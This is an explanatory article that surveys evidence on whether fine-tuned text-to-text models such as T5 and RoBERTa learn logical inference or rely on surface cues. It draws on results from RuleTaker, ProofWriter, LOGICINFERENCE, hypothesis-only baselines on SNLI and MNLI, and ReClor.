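# Do fine-tuned text-to-text models learn logical inference or surface cues?

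## What does it mean to learn inference rather than a surface cue?

A text-to-text model is a language model that reads text and writes its answer as text. The best-known example is T5, which Google researchers introduced in 2019; others include Flan-T5 and BART. Such a model first learns general patterns of language from a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. Researchers have fine-tuned these models on logic questions in English, each with a few facts, a few rules and a statement to judge. The models often answer more than 95% of new questions correctly.

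That score could come from applying the question's rules to its facts, or from relying on cues. A cue is a feature of the input, such as the word "not" or the number of rules, that correlates with the right answer but does not logically determine it. A learned way of answering that relies on cues is a shortcut. Inference and shortcuts are hard to tell apart because they give the same answer on many questions. Most of the founding experiments on this problem date from 2018 to 2022.

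### Theories, queries and labels

The facts and rules in a question form its theory, also called its premises. The statement to judge is the query, or hypothesis. *ROBUSTLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022), which tests how well models cope with small logical changes, labels a query True if the theory proves it, False if the theory proves its negation, and Unknown if the theory proves neither.

Natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, uses the same three-way division, with the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral, but its standard is usually looser. Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022) point out in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* that annotators often treat "Alice is holding a cat" as contradicting "Alice is holding a dog", although she could be holding both. Such labels reflect what people find probable.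 In the formal version of the task, the label is a mathematical fact that a theorem prover can compute, so there is a definite rule for a model to learn.

Even the formal version needs a convention for statements that the theory leaves unsettled. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) uses matching sets of questions under two conventions. Under the open-world assumption, these statements are labeled Unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever the theory does not prove is false, so the only labels are True and False. For example, if a theory contains nothing about whether Anna is young, "Anna is young" is Unknown under the open-world assumption. Under the closed-world assumption, it is False and "Anna is not young" is True.

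The convention also affects how rules apply. In a closed world, the rule "If someone is not young then they are loud" applies to Anna if there is no proof that she is young, whereas in an open world it applies only if "Anna is not young" is stated in the theory or can be proved from it. Tafjord and colleagues allow negated facts and negated conclusions only in their open-world questions, since a closed world makes them redundant.

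Forward chaining is the standard way to work out the labels. It starts with the stated facts, applies every rule whose conditions they meet, and adds the conclusions to the facts. It repeats this until nothing new follows, then checks whether the results include the query or its negation. A question's reasoning depth is the number of steps needed to reach the answer.

Forward chaining does not capture everything that follows in classical logic. One theory from Sanyal and colleagues is "Charlie is tall. If Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall." Classically, Erin must be kind, because otherwise Charlie would not be tall. Plain forward chaining cannot derive this, since no fact meets the rule's condition. So whether an answer is correct depends on the stated semantics. A model that had learned forward chaining perfectly would fail a test with classical labels, but that failure would not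 be evidence of a shortcut.

### One string in, one word out

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) introduced T5 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* and turned every task into the same format. The input is a single string, and its first few words identify the task. For natural language inference, one input contains the premise "I hate pigeons" and the hypothesis "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity", and the target output is the word "entailment". For logic questions, Sanyal and colleagues used a string of the form "answer; question = s; context = T", where s is the query and T is the theory, with the target "answer = True" (or False, or Unknown).

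Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make the target text more probable. For an input x and target y, training minimises −log p(y | x), summed over the word pieces of y. At test time the model outputs the most probable word piece at each step and is not restricted to the permitted labels. Raffel and colleagues note that it could in principle output "hamburger", which they would have counted as wrong, but they never saw a trained model do so.

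Many of the experiments instead used BERT or its successor RoBERTa, which are not text-to-text models. They have an encoder to process the input but no decoder to generate an answer. *BERT* (2018) describes putting a special classification symbol at the front of the input and using the model's final vector at that position, C, as a summary of the whole text. Fine-tuning adds a matrix W with one row of weights for each label, and softmax(CWᵀ) gives the probability of each label. T5 doesn't need this extra layer because it generates the label as text, using the same output vocabulary as in pretraining.

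In both designs, when the target is only a label, the loss depends only on that label. If a shortcut and forward chaining give the same label for every training question, they reach the same loss, and the training data give no reason to prefer either. Which one the model learns will depend on which its architecture and pretraining make easier. This applies to any answer-only model, meaning one that outputs the label without first writing any steps.

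### A cue that matches the logic

This small open-world theory shows how complete the match can be: "Anna is cold. If someone is cold then they are quiet. If someone is quiet then they are not loud." Forward chaining starts from "cold", derives "quiet" from the first rule and "not loud" from the second, and stops. So "Anna is quiet" is True, "Anna is loud" is False, and "Anna is young" is Unknown.

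Now take a procedure that ignores the fact about Anna altogether. It looks for the last word of the query in the conclusions of the rules. If the word stands there without "not", the answer is True. If it stands there after "not", the answer is False. If it is absent, the answer is Unknown. All three answers come out right. Changing the single fact to "Anna is warm" separates the procedure from the logic:

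| Query | Correct label if Anna is cold | Answer from the cue, in both cases | Correct label if Anna is warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna is quiet | True | True | Unknown |
| Anna is loud | False | False | Unknown |
| Anna is young | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

With the new fact, neither rule applies, so all three labels become Unknown and the cue gives the right label only for "young". This is true even if a reader takes "warm" to mean "not cold", because the first rule covers only cold people and doesn't determine whether others are quiet.

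The cue's accuracy on a whole dataset depends on how the questions were generated. Let p be the share of theories in which the fact starts the chain, as "cold" does, and suppose every theory has the same three kinds of query. The cue gets all three queries right in those theories and one of three right in the rest, so its accuracy is p + (1 − p)/3. If p is 0.5, the accuracy is 67%, and a model can gain a lot by reading the fact. If the generator rarely produces theories with a broken chain, so that p is 0.95, a model can score almost 97% without ever using the fact.

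Passing the "warm" test would not show that a model has learned inference either. The model could be using a slightly better shortcut, which first checks whether the fact's adjective appears in the condition of any rule, answers Unknown if it does not, and otherwise uses the cue as before. This shortcut gives the right label in all six cases of the table, but it fails on a theory such as "Anna is cold. If someone is cold then they are young. If someone is warm then they are quiet." Here "cold" appears in a condition and "quiet" in a conclusion, so the shortcut labels "Anna is quiet" True, while the correct label is Unknown. A well-chosen edit can rule out one shortcut, or a family of them, but the model may still be using a more elaborate one.

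### Three claims that often run together

Saying that a model "has learned to reason" can mean that it answers correctly on one distribution of questions, that it answers correctly across the whole problem space, or that its internal process carries out the inference. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

It is easiest to establish that a model answers correctly on one distribution. In an in-distribution test, researchers generate a large set of questions by one process, train the model on most of them and test it on the rest. Tafjord and colleagues, for instance, generated 100,000 questions per dataset and held back 20% for testing. The test questions are new to the model, so a high score rules out simple memorisation of questions and answers. The model could still be relying on cues, because a regularity that the generator puts into the training questions will also be in the test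 questions.

Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large (770 million parameters) on each of four training sets, and it scored 0.99 or 1.00 out of 1 on in-distribution tests. They thought the model could have either understood the task perfectly, which they considered unlikely, or found spurious features. The in-distribution scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations. A model might also apply a rule correctly in short, familiar cases and rely on surface cues elsewhere.

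The claim about the whole problem space is much stronger. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) made it precise by defining a closed world of simple problems. Each has between 5 and 30 adjectives, up to four times as many rules as adjectives, a reasoning depth of at most 6, and a label of True or False. Average accuracy on a uniform random sample can't show whether a model has mastered this space, because more than 99.99% of the sampled problems have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules. A model could fail on every smaller problem and still average above 99%. Mastery therefore has to mean getting each problem right, whatever its size and however it was generated.

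An out-of-distribution test changes the process that produces the questions but keeps the rule of inference fixed. Zhang and colleagues used two generators. One draws the facts and rules first and computes the labels from them; the other assigns the labels first and then draws facts and rules that fit. Both can produce any problem in the space, but with different frequencies. Forward chaining gives the right answer with either generator, so a model that has learned it should not lose accuracy when the generator changes. A large drop in accuracy is therefore good evidence that the model has not mastered the space. A pass is weaker evidence that it has, because the new generator may preserve the surface cue that the model uses.

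The claim about the internal process concerns how the model reaches its answers. Correct answers on every problem would make it very plausible, since the alternative to some general procedure is an enormous table of answers. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2025) count about 469 billion instances of a task with just five one-condition rules over 20 letters. But a model that performs inference need not solve every problem. Zhang and colleagues set the parameters of a BERT model by hand so that the first layer parses the text and each later layer performs one step of forward chaining. With n layers, their construction solves every problem in the space that needs at most n − 2 steps. It performs inference by design but has no guarantee beyond that depth, so a failure on very deep problems does not by itself show that a model relies on cues. The construction also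 proves only that suitable parameters exist, not that training finds them.

Researchers have to intervene inside a trained model to examine the process. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with four decoder-only models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral families, none of them fine-tuned on the task. They replaced the internal activations for one part of the prompt with an average, layer by layer, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. The facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expressions in middle layers and the query in late layers. The order stayed the same when the expressions came before the facts in the prompt.

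That is what one would hope to see from a model that works through a problem in stages, but it holds only for successful cases. Chen and colleagues analysed pairs of prompts that differ in one fact and have opposite answers, and kept only the pairs for which a model answered both prompts correctly. When the facts came first, Qwen3-8B did so for 75.4% of pairs and Mistral-7B for 35.1%, where coin-flipping would give 25%. Maltoni and Ferrara caution more generally that the patterns found in studies of pretrained models may still be sophisticated statistical shortcuts that approximate the logic. They traced the steps of inference in much finer detail, but in a two-layer model that they trained from scratch on symbols, with written-out steps as its targets. Larger models may not work the same way.

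A model can also combine different methods in a single process. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that when Lindsey and colleagues looked inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, they found features that perform addition alongside features that act like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its explanation described carrying digits and omitted the lookup, so that explanation is poor evidence of the process.

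Most of the evidence on fine-tuned text-to-text models concerns their answers, on one distribution or several, and very little concerns the process that produces them. Maltoni and Ferrara list six earlier studies of internal mechanisms, which cover small transformers trained from scratch and models such as GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, but not T5. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) introduced the RuleTaker datasets and trained RoBERTa on them. They claimed only that their models reproduce the input-output behaviour of a formal reasoner, and left open whether the models were "reasoning" at all.

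## What is the best evidence that fine-tuned models learn to infer?

The best evidence comes from models that stay accurate on questions that need longer chains of reasoning than those in training, or that are worded differently. Two projects at the Allen Institute for AI supply most of it. In RuleTaker (2020), a model judged statements against a theory written in English. ProofWriter, which followed later that year, used T5 and also generated proofs.

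### Theories made by a program

Clark and colleagues wrote a program that generates a new theory each time, so a model has to take the rules from the question rather than from memory. The program draws 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules at random. Half of the theories describe people with attributes, as in "Bob is big". The other half describe animals that also have relations to each other, as in "The cat chases the dog". The words come from small pools, such as 14 attributes for people, so the same words recur under different rules. For example, "Big people are rough" may be a rule in one theory and missing from the next. Each rule has one or two conditions and one conclusion, and templates turn the logic into simple English.

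The program then runs forward chaining until nothing new follows. At each reasoning depth, it takes one proven statement as a True query and negates another to get a False query. It adds an equal number of queries about statements that the theory does not prove. Those statements are false under the closed-world assumption, so the program negates half of them to get True queries. True and False are therefore equally common, and the word "not" in a query gives little help in guessing the label.

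Clark and colleagues made five datasets of 100,000 questions each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. A true statement at depth 0 is one of the stated facts. No theory appears in both the training and the test questions. The main model, RoBERTa-large, outputs a single number instead of text, and a positive number counts as True. After fine-tuning on the deepest dataset, it answered 99.2% of the test questions correctly.

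### Longer chains than in training

A model could reach 99% by learning the typical shapes of short chains. Clark and colleagues therefore took the models they had trained on shallow questions and tested them on the test questions from the deepest dataset. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Deepest questions in training | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
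|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.4 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 23.1 | 11.4 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 71.1 | 43.4 | 37.2 |
| 3 | 98.5 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| 5 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence for learned inference. A model trained only on questions up to depth 3 lost almost no accuracy at depths 4 and 5, as we would expect if it had learned to apply rules repeatedly. Memorizing three-step patterns would not obviously explain this result.

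The rows above it are less encouraging. The model trained at depth 0 learned to answer False to every positive statement that the theory did not contain word for word. This shortcut works perfectly on the depth-0 training questions but scores below chance on deep questions, because most of those are about provable facts. Even the model trained up to depth 2, which had seen many two-step chains, got only 37.2% at depth 5. So the training data had to include fairly deep questions before the model generalised to deeper ones. Five steps is also not very deep, and Richardson and Sabharwal built a harder RuleTaker set the following year.

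### Missing premises and new wording

If a model uses the premises, removing one that it needs should change its answer. Clark and colleagues took 5,904 provable statements and deleted each sentence of the theory in turn. A sentence is critical if every proof of the statement uses it, so deleting it makes the right answer False. When a critical sentence was deleted, the model switched to False in 81% of the cases it had originally answered True. When the deleted sentence was irrelevant, the model kept its answer in over 99% of cases.

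This is good evidence that the answers depend on the relevant premises, including facts several steps away from the query. But in 3,895 cases the model still answered True when the statement no longer had a proof, whereas a theorem prover would have changed its answer every time.

Clark and colleagues also tested the models on five rulebases that were not randomly generated. One is a well-known logic puzzle about which birds can fly, and the other four describe electrical circuits, with 5 to 12 rules each. Except for "is", none of the relations in these rulebases appeared in the fine-tuning data. The model trained on the deepest questions got at most one question wrong on each of two wordings of the bird puzzle, and answered over 90% correctly on three of the four circuit rulebases.

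On the largest circuit rulebase it scored only 76.7%, while the model trained up to depth 1 scored 97.5%. Almost all of the errors were on queries that match the conclusion of a rule whose conditions are not met. For example, a rule might state that the bell is ringing if current runs through the circuit and the circuit has a bell. If the circuit has no bell, "The bell is ringing" is false, but it still matches the rule's conclusion. A model would make this mistake if it used the simple cue described earlier, checking whether the query appears among the rules' conclusions and ignoring the facts. Clark and colleagues attribute the errors to the training data, in which similar cases were very rare. The two explanations are compatible, since training doesn't remove a shortcut when the cases where it fails are rare.

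The ParaRules dataset tests more natural language. Its 40,000 questions use facts and rules that crowdworkers rewrote in their own words. "Bob is cold" might become "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold." A model trained on both the template sentences and part of ParaRules scored 98.8% on rewordings it had not seen. The best model without ParaRules training scored 66.6% overall, with 85.8% at depth 0 and 25.4% at depth 4.

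That second result may partly reflect a disagreement about meaning rather than a failure of inference. In one of the rewritten theories, Charlie has "green teeth", whereas in the original Charlie is green. Someone reasoning strictly would not conclude from the rewritten version that Charlie is green, and the dataset would mark this as an error. Clark and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The 98.8%, on the other hand, may overstate the model's ability to infer, because the model could have learned from the training examples which loose paraphrases to accept.

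In a final check, RoBERTa scored 83.3% instead of 99.3% when trained on data in which every word was consistently replaced with a random one. The replacement leaves the logic intact, so the model's knowledge of English evidently made the task easier to learn.

### Why a proof is stronger evidence than a label

Guessing gets a True-or-False question right half of the time, but a proof has to name the right sentences and connect them in the right way. In one example from Tafjord and colleagues, the theory includes two facts, that Charlie is blue and that he is big. It also includes three rules, that blue people are kind, that kind people are young, and that anyone who is big and young is quiet. The proof that Charlie is quiet uses all five sentences. A theory of 19 sentences, about the average size in the deletion test, has 11,628 possible sets of five, so luck can't explain many correct proofs.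 A reader or a program can also check each step without knowing how the model produced it.

Models often answer correctly without giving a correct proof. *PRover* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first system to give proofs for RuleTaker questions. The system adds two classifiers to RoBERTa, one to pick the sentences in the proof and one to pick the links between them. It got 99.3% of the answers right but only 87.1% of the proofs, and 65.1% of the proofs at depth 5. With 10,000 training questions instead of 70,000, it got 87.1% of the answers right but only 42.7% of the proofs. The proof scores are strict, since one wrong link makes the whole proof count as wrong, and the average depth-5 proof had six of its seven links right. Still, the model needed much less training to give correct answers than to give correct proofs.

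The same gap shows up in much newer and larger models that answer from a prompt, without fine-tuning on the task. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 reached similar numbers of correct final answers on mathematics problems, but differed greatly in how many of their proofs human graders accepted. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a query has a proof in Prolog, a logic programming language. On the deepest problems, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 queries unprovable, but it named the missing fact in only 34 of its reasoning summaries. In another 21, it gave as missing facts that the program could prove.

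A correct proof shows that the model can find a valid derivation of the answer from the theory, but the model may have reached its answer in some other way and added the proof afterwards.

### Whole proofs and single steps

Tafjord and colleagues tried two ways of getting proofs from T5-11B, the 11-billion-parameter version of T5. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the theory and the query, then writes the answer and the full proof as one string. The answer comes first, so it cannot depend on the written proof.

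The iterative version takes the theory as input, without the query, and outputs one new statement that follows from a single rule, along with the sentences it used. An ordinary program adds this statement to the theory and runs the model again, repeating this until the model outputs "None". The program then looks for the query, or its negation, in the list of derived statements. If it finds neither, the answer depends on the convention for unproven statements.

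The iterative version trained only on theories from the datasets with maximum depths of 0 to 3. When the all-at-once version trained on questions up to depth 5, the maximum depth in the test, the two versions performed similarly. On the closed-world questions, the all-at-once version got 99.6% of the answers and 97.2% of the proofs right, and the iterative version got 99.7% and 95.4%. The overall proof scores are slightly inflated for both versions because about 8,000 of the 20,000 test questions have no proof, and the correct output for them is just "None".

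The versions differed much more when the all-at-once version was also trained only up to depth 3. The table gives the percentage correct for closed-world questions.

| Depth | Answers, all at once | Answers, iterative | Proofs, all at once | Proofs, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 99.7 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 98.9 | 27.4 | 87.8 |

At depth 5, the all-at-once version gave far more correct answers than correct proofs. The gap was larger on the open-world questions, where 93.7% of the answers were right but only 35.1% of the proofs were. Judged by its answers alone, the model would have seemed to generalise well.

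On closed-world questions at depth 5, T5-Large had higher answer accuracy than the larger T5-11B (92.3% vs. 72.9%) but lower proof accuracy (12.4% vs. 27.4%). Its higher answer accuracy clearly did not come from being better at constructing proofs.

Tafjord and colleagues also tested whether the all-at-once model's proofs agreed with its answers to individual questions. They turned each proof step into a separate question, giving the model only the sentences that the step used. When training had covered the full depth, almost all of the correct proofs passed. When training had stopped at depth 3, about half of the correct proofs for depth-5 questions passed, so only 13.8% of those questions had a proof that was both correct and verified. The steps the model wrote therefore did not always match its answers when it was given each step as a question.

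The iterative version avoids this problem because its answer comes from the steps themselves. It also gives stronger evidence against some shortcuts, because the model never sees the query and so can't use cues that depend on it, such as a word shared between the query and a rule. It transferred well to the hand-written bird and circuit rulebases, where it got 97.0% of answers and 97.0% of proofs right, compared with 85.5% of answers and 84.5% of proofs for the all-at-once version.

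But the ordinary program does a good part of the reasoning by keeping the list of derived facts, repeating the step and comparing the results with the query. T5 has to learn to apply one rule correctly and to recognise when no rule adds anything new. The results are strong evidence that fine-tuning can teach these two skills, but weaker evidence that a model can carry out the whole chain internally before answering. The all-at-once results suggest that T5 had trouble doing so.

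In another task in the ProofWriter experiments, T5 received an open-world theory and a statement that could not be proved from it, and had to list every fact that would, on its own, make the statement provable. It gave exactly the right list for 93.5% of the questions from the deepest dataset and 83.5% of those based on the hand-written rulebases. Such a list is hard to produce from a general impression of the theory, because each fact has to complete a particular proof.

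### More kinds of inference

RuleTaker and ProofWriter mostly test one pattern, in which the conditions of a rule hold and the model adds the conclusion. Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues (2022) used 66 patterns in *LOGICINFERENCE*. One is modus tollens, in which "not p" follows from "if p then q" and "not q". Others involve "for all" and "there is at least one". They trained T5 models with 77 million to 783 million parameters to translate English into logical notation, to list what follows from some premises in one step, and to decide whether a statement follows and give the chain of steps. The inference tasks came in both notation and English.

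They split the data in several ways. The first split was random, and the second kept some inference problems out of training so that the test contained new sequences of rules. In the third, the models trained on problems with up to four premises and were tested on problems with five or more. The largest pretrained model scored 90.5%, 81.4% and 45.7% on these splits, respectively, when it wrote the steps before its final answer. An output counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so an equally valid chain written differently would count as an error.

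The 81.4% is respectable evidence for learned inference, since the model had to combine familiar rules in new ways. But the average includes easy tasks. In the breakdown by task, the medium-sized model scored 98.0% on translation with the second split, but 66.2% on chains of inference in notation and 59.5% on chains in English.

The low score on longer problems does not by itself show that the model failed to learn the rules of inference. The drop must come partly from difficulty handling longer texts, because the medium-sized model's score on translation, which requires no inference, also fell from 97.5% to 39.3% when the problems had more premises.

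Ontañón and colleagues found no clear difference in performance overall when they moved the answer from the beginning of the output to the end, so that the models could write out the steps first.

They also report that the models did surprisingly well on early versions of the dataset because of surface cues. The program that built the problems numbered its variables in the order in which it applied the rules, so names like "p_1" revealed part of the chain. The order of the premises revealed more. Scores fell after the researchers renamed the variables and shuffled the premises. This is a rare case of researchers finding the shortcut behind a T5 model's high scores and removing it before publication. They may have missed other cues, but the remaining scores are more credible as a result.

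### High scores on synthetic data

In *Towards LOGIGLUE* (2023), Luo, Kumbhar and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5-large, a version of the text-to-text model T5 with extra training on following instructions, separately on each of ten reasoning datasets. It scored 99.4% on ProofWriter and 99.7% on RuleBERT, both synthetic sets of rules. It scored 66.7% on FOLIO, whose questions were written by people, and 37.9% on LogiQA, whose questions come from exams.

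Luo and colleagues suspected that the synthetic datasets contain "heuristic patterns" that a model can learn more easily than the underlying logic. They argue that more training data doesn't explain the gap, because ANLI, a natural language inference dataset, had over 160,000 training examples and the model still scored only 61.2% on it.

It is reasonable to suspect that the model uses a heuristic, but this comparison doesn't show that it does. Questions written by people have more varied language, often need background knowledge, and can have debatable labels. A model that had learned to apply explicit rules perfectly could do badly on them. To show that the model uses a heuristic, one has to name the heuristic and test the model on questions where that heuristic gives the wrong answer.

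LogiT5, which is Flan-T5-large fine-tuned on all ten datasets together, scored 98.9% on ProofWriter's test questions, but 65.3% on the hand-written bird and circuit questions and 70.2% on the crowdworkers' paraphrases. It had not trained on either of the last two sets. The bird and circuit questions use the same kind of rules as ProofWriter. The iterative ProofWriter scored 97.0% on them, though with a model more than ten times as large and a program to handle the repetition. Very high scores on familiar questions are evidently a poor predictor of scores on unfamiliar ones.

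### Newer evidence from other models

More recent experiments support the claim that fine-tuning or training can teach inference, though most of them used decoder-only models. Xia, Atrey and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?*, fine-tuned Llama 3 to write formal proofs and used a program to check them. The program accepts any valid proof, so the model doesn't have to reproduce a reference proof. After training on 9,000 synthetic proofs, the 8-billion-parameter version got 98% right at depth 7, while GPT-4o, given only a few examples in its prompt, got 70%. However, the training data included proofs of depth 7, and accuracy declined as proofs became more complex.

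Answer-only models can also do better than the all-at-once results suggest. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained small decoder-only models from scratch on symbolic logic problems. They made cues less useful by adding pairs of problems that look very similar but have opposite labels. They also trained each model both to answer directly and to write out the steps. In models with enough layers, direct answers were nearly as accurate as written-out reasoning, even on problems with a different structure or more symbols than those in training. For chains longer than those in training, the models still needed to write out the steps.

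Studies of models' internal workings also provide some evidence. *Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) describes a small transformer that climbs a tree, one level per layer, to find the next step. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model's internal activations. Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, studied the larger LLaMA on ProofWriter questions. For most examples, they could recover information about the correct tree of steps from the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between words. The intervention in the small model is stronger evidence, because a model may contain information without using it. Neither study is about T5, but together they make it hard to argue that transformers can only learn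 shortcuts.

### What a learned rule would predict

If fine-tuning has taught a model to apply the rules in any theory, its accuracy should not depend much on wording. Consistently replacing all the names and adjectives, or rewriting a rule in a form that is equivalent under the stated semantics, leaves every proof intact. Xia and colleagues propose a strict test of this, in which a model that can prove something about p and q should also be able to prove it when any other formulas take their place.

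Resampling with a different program should not matter either, even if it produces more rules, fewer facts, or more queries that match the conclusion of a rule whose conditions fail. The errors on the largest circuit rulebase and those that remained after deleting a critical sentence are both reasons to doubt this.

Finally, accuracy should hold up when there are more sentences to search and longer chains to follow. Al-Negheimish and colleagues argue that a model with a robust procedure should also solve problems deeper than the shallow ones in RuleTaker and ProofWriter. Of the eight reasoning models they tested, most scored close to chance beyond depth 10, and the best, GPT-5.5, fell to 67% at depth 20. Longer inputs explain only part of this decline. When the researchers kept the input the same and varied the chain length, the average accuracy of four models still fell from 85.5% at depth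 0 to 68.3% at depth 10.

This last prediction needs a qualification for answer-only models, since their number of layers limits how many steps they can perform. But that limit comes from the architecture, so it should stay roughly the same whatever the depth of the training questions. In RuleTaker, it changed with training depth. The same architecture failed at depth 5 after training on questions up to depth 2, but succeeded after training on questions up to depth 3.

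## Can the answer be guessed without the premises?

A question that requires inference from a theory should be unanswerable when the theory is hidden. If a classifier can still answer the questions, they contain cues that could let a model score well without applying any rules. Researchers look for these cues with a partial-input baseline, a classifier that sees only part of each question.

### How a partial-input baseline works

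Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe the procedure in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. The researcher chooses which part of the question to keep, such as the query or the answer options, and deletes the rest from both the training and the test questions. The researcher then trains a new classifier on the shortened training questions and measures its accuracy on the shortened test questions. Training a new classifier is important because a model trained on complete questions might do badly on shortened ones just because they look unfamiliar.

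The result should be compared with both chance and the majority-class score. Chance is one divided by the number of labels, so 33.3% for True, False and Unknown. The majority-class score is what a classifier gets by always giving the most common label, and it can be much higher than chance. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone for ten datasets. On SICK, which has three labels, the classifier got 56.9% right by giving every test question the most common label.

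A partial-input baseline tests a dataset rather than a model. The classifiers it uses are usually far simpler than T5, but any cue they can find is also available to a T5 model fine-tuned on the same questions.

### Hypotheses that gave the label away

The best-known results concern SNLI and MNLI, two large datasets for natural language inference. For SNLI, crowdworkers read a photo caption and wrote three hypotheses, one that was definitely true given the caption (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely not true (contradiction). For MNLI, crowdworkers wrote hypotheses in the same way for more varied texts, including fiction and telephone conversations.

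In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right on SNLI, where the majority-class score is 34.3%. On MNLI's two test sets it got 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the majority class. Poliak and colleagues used a neural network and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI.

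To find the words responsible, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each word w appears with each label l:

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

If the three labels are equally common, about 33% of the hypotheses containing an uninformative word would have each label. In SNLI, "Nobody" appeared in 52 hypotheses, all of them contradictions. Of the hypotheses containing "sleeping", 88% were contradictions. For "tall", 93% were neutral, and for "instrument", 90% were entailments.

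The way workers wrote the hypotheses explains these cues. Many captions describe an activity, and a quick way to contradict one is to write that the person is asleep. To write something that must be true, a worker can replace "guitar" with "instrument". To write something that might be true, the worker can add a detail, such as a person's height or a reason for what they are doing. Gururangan and colleagues noticed that the example in SNLI's own instructions changed dogs in a field to "animals outdoors", and both words became signs of entailment. Length was also a cue, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral.

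Removing a few words would not solve the problem. Even the most informative words were fairly rare, so the 67% came from many small cues. Deleting questions can also create new cues. For example, deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign that the label is neutral or entailment.

Replacing the crowdworkers with a language model doesn't seem to help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses got 72% right on SNLI, but 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4. The classifier had never trained on GPT-4's sentences, so GPT-4 probably produces many of the same patterns as the crowdworkers, but more consistently.

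### A model may not use an available cue

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test questions into those that their hypothesis-only classifier had answered correctly ("easy") and the rest ("hard"). They gave the full questions to three of the best models of the time. The strongest got 93.4% of the easy SNLI questions right but only 72.7% of the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis.

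I think that conclusion is stronger than the numbers allow.

The hard set contains only examples that the simple classifier got wrong, so a model that relied on the same cues would have done very badly on it. The fine-tuned model scored 72.7%, so it was using the premise, or at least cues that the classifier had missed.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI and chose questions that simple classifiers could answer, most likely because of cues. They then rewrote each premise by hand so that a different label became correct, without changing the hypothesis. One hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she walks the ox in a green field, so the label is contradiction. In the edited premise the ox carries her through the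 Sahara, so the label becomes entailment, but any cue in the hypothesis still points to contradiction.

RoBERTa got about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI questions right, so it was clearly not relying on the hypothesis alone. It got only 42% right when the edit changed the label from neutral to entailment. The experiment doesn't show how the model used the premise, since comparing the wording of the two sentences would count as using it.

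The difference between a model's scores with and without the premise also shows how much the premise helps it. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, a collection of questions meant to fool existing models. RoBERTa trained on ANLI got 43.3% right on the second of its three test sets, and a version that saw only the hypotheses got 42.6%. On MNLI, the same two models got about 86% and 52%. RoBERTa had therefore learned to use premises, but this gave it almost no advantage on the harder ANLI test set.

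### Answer options in logic exams

The options in multiple-choice questions can contain cues to the answer. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) collected 6,138 logical reasoning questions for *ReClor*, mostly from the GMAT and LSAT, two admission exams for graduate study in the United States. Each has a short passage, a question and four options. Although specialists wrote these exams, five models fine-tuned on the options alone got 42% to 43% of the test questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

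The individual cues were weak. Correct options averaged 23.1 word pieces and wrong ones 21.8, and a few words, such as "thereby", appeared unusually often in correct options.

To separate the questions with cues from the rest, Yu and colleagues trained each of the five models four times with different random seeds. If any model got a question right all four times from the options alone, they put it in the easy set. A model that guesses has a 0.39% chance of doing this on each question, so it would do it on about four of the 1,000 test questions. The easy set has 440 questions, and the other 560 form the hard set. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for RoBERTa-large, an encoder model, and for graduate students.

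| Who answered, and what they saw | All | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, options only | 43.2 | 69.5 | 22.5 |
| RoBERTa, question and options | 45.8 | 72.0 | 25.2 |
| RoBERTa, passage, question and options | 55.6 | 75.5 | 40.0 |
| The same, after training on RACE | 65.1 | 78.9 | 54.3 |
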